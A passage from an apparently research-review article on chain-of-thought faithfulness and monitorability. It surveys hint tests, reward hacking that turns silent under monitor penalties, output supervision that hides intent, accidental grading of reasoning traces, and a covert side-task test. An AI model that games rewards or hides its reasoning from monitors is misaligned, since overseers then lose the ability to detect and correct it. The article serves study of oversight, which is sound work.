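Two language models given the same instructions can also disagree about whether a trace is faithful. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* includes a law question on which R1 switched to the correct option, B, after seeing it in the metadata. In its trace, R1 works through the relevant rule of evidence, reaches B, and adds "The metadata says answer is B, so that confirms." Claude 3 Opus judged the trace faithful, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because the legal argument seemed enough to reach B without the metadata.

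Both verdicts are reasonable. R1 may have found the answer unaided on its second try, in which case the trace is accurate. Or the metadata may have determined its answer, in which case R1 disclosed the hint but understated its role. A judge who sees only the text can't tell which happened. Comparing answers with and without the hint gives better evidence of influence, but only over many questions.

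### Cues that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but AI agents also use software tools to retrieve information from emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues built a test called FACE-Eval to see whether the cue's source affects how faithful the reasoning is (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026).

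In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model is given a cue about the user's politics. The cue appears, with identical wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call that the researchers wrote into the conversation. It can be explicit, such as a short summary of the user's views, or implicit, such as an email chain. The test has 5,000 prompts with cues and 100 without, and covers political, ethical and other preferences.

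FACE-Eval uses a stricter standard than a mention of the cue. The trace must state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. Gema and colleagues report three rates:

- the cue-following rate (CFR), the share of answers that match the preference;
- the verbalised commitment rate (VCR), the share of those answers whose trace states the intention;
- the unverbalised adoption rate (UAR), the share of all answers that match the preference without such a statement, so that UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

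The last rate, UAR, is useful for comparing models that follow cues at different rates. A model that follows 40% of cues and discloses this in three-quarters of those cases has a UAR of 10%. A model that follows 5% and discloses this in a quarter of those cases has a UAR of 3.75%. An ordinary hint test would rank the first model as more faithful, even though it tailors its answers without disclosing it more than twice as often.

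All 15 open-weight models stated the intention less often when the cue came through a tool result rather than a user message, and when it was implicit rather than explicit. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Poor comprehension doesn't seem to be the reason. When 11 of the models were asked only to identify the preference in the material, each was right more than 80% of the time.

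Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. A system prompt asking the model to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but for some of them, including Qwen 3.5, this was largely because undisclosed tailoring increased for user messages. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

An answer can match a preference even if the cue had no effect. The test uses both sides of every preference, so a model with a fixed opinion would match half the cues, and the observed match rates were 43–58%, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without a cue, but they did not use a chance correction like α, and some of the remaining matches may still be accidental.

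### How much the omissions matter

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Fazl Barez and colleagues take the most sceptical view, that a trace isn't an explanation at all. They argue that traces often diverge from the process that produced the answer, since a model can rely on shortcuts that never appear in the text. They also object that researchers too readily treat chain of thought as a way to interpret models, as about 25% of the papers they surveyed did. The share was 38% among papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and 63% among papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27). Their objection is strongest when someone uses a trace to rule out an influence. For example, if a trace about a diagnosis doesn't mention the patient's race, that is poor evidence that race played no part.

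Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests count incomplete traces as unfaithful, although any short text about a large parallel computation must leave things out. In their experiments with Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, many of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them for some models. They also found that a hint can influence the answer by biasing the arguments in the trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint.

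*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes hidden hints in much the same way, and argues that such nudges could cause some harmful behaviour but could not support complex scheming. But a nudge towards a biased decision is harmful even without scheming. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the candidate now presented as a woman 70% of the time. Across 100 trials, its explanations never gave gender as a reason.

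In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), the evaluator METR proposed asking instead whether a trace contains enough information for a developer to monitor the model in practice. METR suggested thinking of the trace more as a tool the model uses for memory and planning than as an account of its reasoning. The trace would then be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

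To test this, METR's researchers gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell from the trace that a model had used the clue. The important distinction was whether the model needed to reason in writing to use it. A clue like "the answer is C" requires no reasoning. Another clue might tell the model to divide 12 × 17 + 58 by 4 and count the remainder in options past (A). The sum is 262 and the remainder is 2, so the answer is again C, but a model that has to write out the arithmetic will reveal the clue. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for the monitor to detect it.

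This fits the theoretical argument about tasks that need more sequential steps than the network has layers. It also doesn't conflict with the lower faithfulness that Anthropic's researchers found on harder questions, because the hints were always easy to use, however hard the question. The researchers also noted that none of their tasks required a chain of thought. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* compared simple hints with hints that required computation, using 11 models from six families. Models followed simple hints without disclosing them at well above the baseline rate, but for hints that required computation the rate was close to the baseline.

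METR's result therefore supports monitoring for plans and calculations that a model must work out in writing. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring would reveal the influence of a professor's opinion, a candidate's gender or a user's politics, which can change an answer without any written work.

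## From March 2025: what happens when the reasoning text itself is rewarded or penalised

When a model's reasoning trace contains a plan to cheat, the developer can treat the plan as a warning or penalise it. OpenAI researchers tried both in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They first had GPT-4o monitor a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's most advanced at the time, while it trained on programming tasks. The model was rewarded for passing a set of tests, and it found two ways to pass without doing the work, which it came to use on nearly every task. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the traces, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

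### Penalising stated intent

The researchers then made the monitor part of the reward. They used a less advanced model, and tasks on which a program could independently check whether the model had cheated. When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more and more often. It openly wrote in its traces that it was cheating, and halfway through training a monitor that read only the traces caught almost every case. In another run, the model was rewarded for passing the tests without setting off the monitor. It cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of that cheating.

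The idealised formula helps to explain this. An outcome reward cancels out of the relative probabilities of the traces behind an answer, but a reward R(z, a) that also depends on the trace does not:

π*(z | x, a) ∝ π_ref(z | x, a) · exp(R(z, a)/β)

Suppose a model solves a task properly on 20% of its attempts, cheats and says so on 38%, cheats without saying so on 2%, and fails on 40%. The monitor flags exactly the attempts that mention cheating, and an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests without being flagged. The table shows the ideal result for two strengths of optimisation, given by the factor exp(1/β).

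| | Genuine | Cheats and says so | Cheats silently | Fails | Cheating caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 38% | 2% | 40% | 95% |
| Factor of 9 | 65% | 14% | 7% | 14% | 68% |
| Factor of 1,000 | 91% | 0.2% | 9% | 0.2% | 2% |

Cheating falls from 40% of attempts to about 20% and then 9%, so the model does behave better. But silent cheating rises from 2% to 9%, and by the end the monitor is nearly useless.

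In the example, cheating can only make up a small share of the successful attempts, because silent cheating was rare to begin with. In real training, that share can grow. Baker and colleagues compared the penalised model with the ordinary one by drawing up to 32 solutions from each until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the penalised model gave more genuine solutions and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted solutions that cheated rose quickly for the penalised model and stayed low for the ordinary one. Discarding flagged attempts keeps the rest in their original proportions, whereas reinforcement learning can shift them towards whatever is easiest to learn. The drawback of discarding is that it can leave no solution at all. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected everything the ordinary model produced.

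The cheating in this experiment was simple, and a monitor that could also see the model's actions would have had a better chance of catching it. Models might find it hard to carry out more elaborate schemes without planning them in writing. Stopping the training early would have kept the benefit, but the researchers knew when to stop only because they had a separate measure of cheating, which developers usually lack. Baker and colleagues therefore advised against strongly optimising the trace, even if models trained without this are slightly less capable or cost more to run. They called this disadvantage a monitorability tax.

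### Necessity and propensity

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It gives two reasons to expect reasoning traces to be informative. The first is necessity, since a transformer has to write down intermediate results on tasks with enough sequential steps, and pretraining on human text makes it likely to write them in language people understand. The second is propensity, since models often write out their reasons even when they don't need to.

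Monitoring is more dependable when a model needs to write out its reasoning than when it merely tends to, because a tendency is easier to train away. The paper argues that the gravest harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of a developer's control, will probably require long planning, and therefore written reasoning. This is consistent with the OpenAI experiment, in which the cheating was simple enough that the model apparently didn't need to write about it first. The paper also lists cases in which traces revealed sabotage, manipulated data or flaws in an evaluation, but acknowledges that nobody knows which of these models needed to write down what they wrote.

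The paper describes four developments that could make traces less informative:

- much more reinforcement learning on outcomes, which could move traces away from readable language;
- direct rewards for traces that are short, valid, inoffensive or written in a certain style;
- indirect pressure, for example from raters who see the traces, or from rewards on the output that also change the trace;
- new architectures that do long reasoning in their activations and not in text.

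Indirect pressure can be very slight. When OpenAI's monitor flagged cheating, the researchers fixed the task that allowed it. Baker and colleagues point out that this removes only the kinds of cheating the monitor can find, so other kinds might gradually become more common. They had seen no evidence of this.

The paper recommended that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version. The authors thought a developer could reasonably supervise the reasoning if doing so made models much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They made no recommendation about showing traces to users, because public traces could create pressure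 to make them look safe. They warned that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have reasoned without writing its reasoning down.

Developers have partly followed the advice on publication. In April 2026 OpenAI promised to include monitorability results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. It also added results to the cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, and found that none of the three covered all four of the audit's indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misconduct, and how much better monitors do with the trace than without it.

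### When the grader sees only the output

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, shows that training can produce traces that hide bad behaviour from a monitor even if developers try to avoid the problem in OpenAI's experiment by keeping the monitor away from the trace during training and penalising only bad outputs. The paper identifies two mechanisms.

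A model that learns to make its outputs look safe, for example by avoiding a subject, may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning traces too, because the same weights produce both. The reward doesn't require this.

The other mechanism comes from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The output depends on the tokens before it, so a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely. When the output earns a reward, training reinforces the trace too. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task under GRPO, four with candid traces that mention a dubious plan and four with bland ones. A grader that scores only the outputs approves one of the candid attempts and three of the bland ones. Half the attempts succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages sum to 1 − 3 = −2 for the candid traces and 3 − 1 = +2 for the bland ones, so training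 favours bland traces even though the grader scored only the outputs.

When training can change only how often the model writes each kind of trace, it therefore changes the mix of traces behind each output. In the example, the grader rejects three candid attempts for every bland one, so a reader of the traces would find the plan behind 75% of the bad outputs. Suppose training reduces candid traces from half of all attempts to a tenth, and each kind is still as likely to lead to a bad output. Candid traces then lead to bad outputs in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5% of attempts, and bland traces in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%. Bad outputs have fallen from 50% of attempts to 30%, but a reader would find the plan behind only 25% of them.

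The paper introduces two mitigations for these mechanisms. Compared with regular training, they achieved a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance, meaning that at least one got better and neither got worse.

The finding makes a developer's promise not to grade reasoning traces less reassuring. Even without directly rewarding concealment, training can indirectly encourage a model to hide its aims whenever candid reasoning tends to precede outputs that a grader scores poorly. The strength of this effect depends on the reward, so researchers later developed a framework for classifying rewards before training begins.

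### Rewards that saw the trace by accident

A developer can also reward or penalise traces by mistake. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which predict how much people would like a response. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

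Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the finished model, but thinks it plausible that Mythos Preview became somewhat better at reasoning without showing it, or at keeping secrets. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it did just as well, so there was no sign of a private code in that test. A less reassuring result came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. Earlier Claude models had almost never succeeded when they wrote long traces, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had trained with the same error and did not reach that rate, so the error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

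The safety research group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). A separate error had already exposed the reasoning traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of training. Reward models had also been given the traces of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If that error affected 8% of episodes, the chance of 100 random inputs all looking clean would be 0.92 to the power 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at least a 99% chance of missing the smaller error. For a more thorough test, Redwood suggests automatically altering the trace, leaving the rest of the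 episode unchanged, and checking whether the reward changes.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes. OpenAI later built a system to detect them, scanned its past training runs, and found that some of its graders had read traces too. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The faulty grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the traces had no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the error and got a similar monitorability score.

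Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) mostly accepts this conclusion. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have raised about releasing the models. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts, training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing anything OpenAI measured. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed evidence of this sort.

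Even small percentages can matter in a very large training run. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the trace had changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. If the run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 1% of 1.5% of it would be 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI also tested how much deliberate grading of traces it takes to alter them. Nearly all of these experiments used more affected samples than the released models had received, and the traces did not change substantially. The review finds this convincing for the properties that OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a habit that appears once in a thousand traces might respond differently.

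Other influences on these models' traces may matter more than accidental exposure. Anthropic begins training each Claude model on transcripts from earlier ones, and this chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also sometimes writes text that resembles its reasoning in messages to the user, where training favours a pleasant style. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that this kind of spillover is a larger cause than the accidents, but presents this as a guess. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) likewise finds that training on model-generated data can give a model more control over its trace.

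### Rewarding traces that predict the answer

Another option is to put pressure on the trace deliberately, but in favour of disclosure. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a model for traces that help to predict what it does next. They measure this with the conditional mutual information between the trace z and the answer a, given the question x:

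I(a; z | x) = E[ log ( p(a | x, z) / p(a | x) ) ]

The quantity is zero if the model's actual answer is no easier to predict from the question and trace together than from the question alone. It grows as the trace makes that answer easier to predict.

A monitor usually wants to know one property of the answer, such as whether it cheats. Call this property y. If y depends only on the question and the answer, then

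I(a; z | x) = I(y; z | x) + I(a; z | x, y)

Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace can improve the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most √(2 I(y; z | x)). A trace unrelated to the answer is therefore useless for monitoring, but a trace that is informative about the answer may not help either. Suppose a trace always reveals which software library a program will use but never whether the program cheats. If the choice of library is unrelated to cheating, the total is positive but the first term is zero. Anyone who maximises the total is assuming that traces which predict the answer better will also reveal the properties that matter.

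GRPO makes the quantity easy to estimate, because it already produces a group of G attempts at each question. For attempt i, the estimate is

Î_i = log p(a_i | x, z_i) − log [ (1/G) Σ_k p(a_i | x, z_k) ]

The first term is the probability the model assigns to an answer after that answer's own trace. The second is the average of the answer's probability after each trace in the group. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, and the estimate is log(0.8/0.25) = 1.16. If the probability were 0.8 after all four traces, the estimate would be zero, because the answer's own trace would predict it no better than the others.

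Every number in this formula comes from the model being trained. The calculation needs no monitor to read the trace and no labels for good and bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the answer, so that long answers have no advantage, and cap the resulting reward.

They tested it on three kinds of task: short programming problems, hard mathematics problems, and translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. Each task had a flaw that let a model score well without doing the task. The main experiments trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with the task reward alone, then with a second reward for not setting off a monitor, and then with the mutual-information reward added to both. The last combination was meant to test whether the mutual-information reward could protect the trace while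 the second reward pushed the model to deceive the monitor.

Even with the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, a model trained only to pass tests had described its cheating openly. The difference may depend on how much thought the cheating took. In the mathematics task, for example, the prompt hinted at the flaw, and the model could exploit it without planning.

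The reward for not triggering the monitor made matters worse on all three tasks. On the programming problems, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then resumed cheating once it could get past the monitor, much as Baker and colleagues' results would suggest. Adding the mutual-information reward kept the monitor accurate. Cheating disappeared on the programming problems, never became established in mathematics, and fell but persisted on the Lean task. On programming and mathematics, the monitor ended up nearly as accurate as when the researchers used the true labels to reward traces that led it to the right verdict.

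The researchers also graded the final traces for legibility and coverage on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scale. Legibility was above 3.9 in every run, including those where the traces misled the monitor. The table gives the coverage scores.

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

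The new reward substantially raised coverage on two of the tasks. In mathematics, though, a model that fooled its monitor scored almost as high as one that didn't.

A model might earn this reward simply by copying its answer into the trace. To see whether a more capable model would do so, Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on graduate-level science questions. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of its traces contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% with a prompt stating that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% with one explaining the formula and how to exploit it. A judge model found deliberate gaming in about 1% of the traces with either of these prompts. Anwar and colleagues see no meaningful effect on the estimated information, but it was 26% higher with the first of these prompts than with the ordinary one, so copying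 may have helped a little.

Copying the answer into the trace raises the reward less than it might seem, because the reward compares each trace with others. If the model would give the same answer after any of them, copying it adds nothing. For the same reason, the reward gives no incentive for an informative trace when the model always answers a question the same way. The theory also covers only properties that can be determined from the question and the answer, so it may not apply to a monitor that looks for something about the model itself, such as whether it knows it is being tested. A model could in principle raise the score with a code that only it can read, although the researchers found no general tendency to do so.

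The first experiments left open whether the reward could repair traces that had already become less informative. In October 2026 the same group made the reward a separate stage at the end of training, with no monitor involved. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports tests on three models whose traces the team had made less monitorable in different ways: by compressing them, by training against a monitor, and by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the stage made unsafe responses easier to predict, both for monitors that read the trace and for probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations.

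## From mid-2025: how much of the work the written steps do

A trace can make a model's answer easy to predict without having helped produce it. If the answer is effectively fixed before the model writes anything, the steps that follow may lead to it without affecting it. From mid-2025, researchers tried to measure how often this happens and how far into a trace the answer becomes fixed.

The most direct tests are the ones Lanham and colleagues used in 2023: altering a step, or cutting the trace short and making the model answer at once, which is now called forced answering. Other tests look inside the network. Researchers can train a probe to predict a model's eventual answer from its activations. A lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The simplest version, the logit lens, computes

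p_ℓ = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the vector of activations at layer ℓ, norm rescales it, W is the matrix the network normally uses after its last layer to score every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

These tests measure different things. Suppose the question about the pens had four options, and a probe predicted 146 before the model had written a word. The activations would contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model might not be using that information, and might still need the written multiplication to answer correctly. Deleting the multiplication would test this. But if the answer stayed the same, the model might have multiplied internally to make up for the missing line.

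### Writing on after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. They trained probes on the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, forced the models to answer early, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to read the partial trace and say which option the model had committed to, if any. Probes that used a single token's activations did little better than chance, so the researchers used a type that learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

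On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while Gemini could name the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The gap between the probe's and Gemini's rates of improvement over the trace was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b. On hard questions, R1's text therefore tracked its activations more closely than gpt-oss-120b's did.

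One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. Before the trace began, the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. However, high confidence partway through a trace doesn't make the rest redundant. On a question about Python, the probe had reached 90% confidence in one option when, at step 38, R1 wrote that Python 2 and Python 3 differ. Both the text and the probe's prediction then changed.

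The paper's abstract states that backtracking and "aha" moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but the figures show a weaker pattern. In R1's MMLU traces, these moments made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. The comparison is also partly circular, because any trace in which such a moment lowered the probe's confidence below 90% was excluded from the high-confidence group. When the researchers looked for confidence shifts within ten steps of these moments, the results differed between models and datasets.

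The probes could also save computation. Stopping R1 on MMLU once the probe was 95% confident kept 97% of its accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens, so even on hard questions R1 could skip much of its text with little loss of accuracy. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.) In smaller models trained on R1's output, the answer became readable later in the trace, which fits the earlier finding that less capable models rely more on their written steps.

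In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on activations at the last token before the chain of thought. They concluded that ordinary instruction-tuned chat models also often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

### Nine models, step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After each step of a trace, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. Their score is the share of steps on which these two measures agree. If a model is committed from step 3 of a ten-step trace but first writes the answer at step 9, the measures disagree on steps 3 to 8, and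 the score is 40%.

The average score was 61.9%, and scores varied more between benchmarks than between models. The table shows the nine models' average score on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Average agreement | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science) | 78% | 70–81% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 75% | 51–90% |
| Logical deduction | 72% | 49–87% |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | 68% | 50–91% |
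| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 53–74% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam subjects) | 52% | 13–92% |
| ProsQA (planning) | 27% | 4–37% |

The high score on GPQA-Diamond agrees with Boppana and colleagues' result, but the MMLU-Pro scores raise doubts about the measure. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 both scored 90%, while the 14-billion version scored 19%, and it is hard to see why only the middle model would reason so differently. The text check is also crude, because it counts a trace as having reached the correct answer even if the trace mentions that answer only as one possibility.

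In 58.0% of the mismatches that the researchers classified, the model kept writing while the probability of the answer barely moved. Replacing these steps with text from elsewhere changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting a trace off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. The result from cutting traces is less surprising than the one from replacing steps, since a random cut may come before the answer has formed.

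The logit lens seems to detect something the models use. Li and colleagues removed the component of the activations that pointed towards the answer. In the setting with the largest effect, this changed the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 55% of cases.

Agreement tended to be lower where writing a trace improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42). This seems to conflict with the argument that traces are most informative when a model needs them, but the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA and was no longer statistically significant when calculated from ranks instead of raw values. A trace can also be necessary until the answer forms and unnecessary afterward, which would produce both a large accuracy gain and low agreement.

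Training also changed the mix of mismatches. In 57.6% of the mismatches from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the model kept writing after its answer had settled, and another 7.1% were confident disagreements between the lens and the text. In a version trained on R1's output, the shares were 37.4% and 28.9%. A monitor designed to catch the first kind could therefore miss much of the second.

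### Which steps matter

People and automated graders often assess a trace one step at a time, on the assumption that the text of a step shows how much it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this in September 2026. They define a step's importance as the change it makes to the chance that the model ends at the answer it actually gave:

importance of step t = P(answer | trace including step t) − P(answer | trace before step t)

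The researchers estimated each probability by having the model finish the trace 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, a step where the model suggested checking the setup for an error left the probability unchanged. A later step sounded similar, but in it the model questioned the coordinates of point A and found a sign error, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps that a small Qwen3 model wrote on mathematics problems were consequential. Many responses to easy problems had no consequential steps, while responses to AIME problems nearly always had at least one. When the model judged who was in the wrong in everyday disputes, 58% of its responses had a consequential step, but only 15% did when the researchers added a cue to the prompt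 that suggested an answer.

Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the consequential steps from the text alone. Models without special training did poorly, so the researchers trained some for the task and checked the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important. In responses with wrong answers, 55–60% of those steps were consequential, close to the maximum of 61–62% that measurement noise allowed. In responses with correct answers, only 8–16% were, against a maximum of 72%. Wrong responses may be easier partly because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which any reader can recognise.

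A step can score zero for importance and still be necessary. For example, a model might reliably track the order of five shuffled cards by writing down each new order. The model needs every line, but no line changes its chance of success, because it would have written something equivalent anyway. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, using a logic problem as their example.

The same point weakens their conclusion that the model had effectively solved some problems before it began to write. They infer this from responses in which the model was likely to be right from the first step, whose share rose from 24% to 61% with extended thinking switched on. Each estimate of that likelihood came from letting the model write the rest of its trace, so the model may have needed that writing to succeed.

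### Correct answers with invalid traces

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems, which took 23 operations, came with an invalid trace. The share was 0.5% at 15 operations, the most in the training data, and 7.5% at 20. The researchers could check whole traces automatically because the program that generated the problems also recorded which quantities each step should use.

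The check behind these figures is strict. In one problem, each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees, which is 21. A trace fails if it counts a manatee's organs by adding the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, even though the total is right. Some of the invalid traces may therefore contain only harmless substitutions. Others may have reached the right answer by luck, since always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. At 23 operations, almost half of the invalid traces behind correct answers were too malformed for the checking program to parse. Still, the rise from 0.5% to 31.6% means that a correct answer became much weaker evidence of valid reasoning as the problems grew beyond the size of those in the training data.

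Features that look like planning can also come from the training data. The training solutions for such problems computed only the quantities they needed. Models trained on them did the same, which earlier researchers took as evidence that the models planned ahead. Models trained on padded solutions wrote padded ones. When asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the models sometimes still computed quantities that only the original question needed. This happened in 3.7% of correct responses to problems of 20 operations, compared with 0.4% for the original question.

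### Training on corrupted traces

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the terms "reasoning traces" and "thinking traces". They argue that the terms imply that the text resembles the steps a person would take and reveals the model's thinking. They consider this dangerous because it confuses people about what the models are and how to use them, and leads to questionable research.

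Some of the same researchers reported evidence for this view in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained models on traces swapped between problems, so each trace was unrelated to its question. These models kept writing invalid traces, yet they did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and often better, especially on problems unlike those in training.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which Kambhampati co-wrote, repeated the experiment on school mathematics, where irrelevant traces worked much less well. The researchers also scrambled the words in the opening sentences of some training traces and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

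| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

One model answered 82% of problems correctly while writing about unrelated ones, which shows that a model can reach correct answers without relying on its trace. The irrelevant traces did not help, since a model with no trace did better. On longer problems, the model did little better than guessing with irrelevant traces, whereas with valid ones it reached 83% accuracy at 20 operations. The partly scrambled traces all failed the validity check, but with 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model was still more than twice as accurate at 20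 operations as the one without a trace, evidently because the intact sentences carried useful results.

These experiments show that a network can learn to write traces that have nothing to do with its answers if the traces and answers in its training data are unrelated. They are weak evidence about large reasoning models, which are first trained on vast amounts of human text where the working is usually relevant to the conclusion. The models in the school mathematics study were also small, with only 124 million parameters.

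### Traces as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, also reject the idea that a trace explains the model's computation, but they give it a definite function. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board then holds everything that the next interval can build on. If S_k is the text after k tokens and M is the network, with its random choices fixed in advance, the process is

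S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. In practice the network stores activations from earlier tokens to save time, but it could recompute them all from the text.

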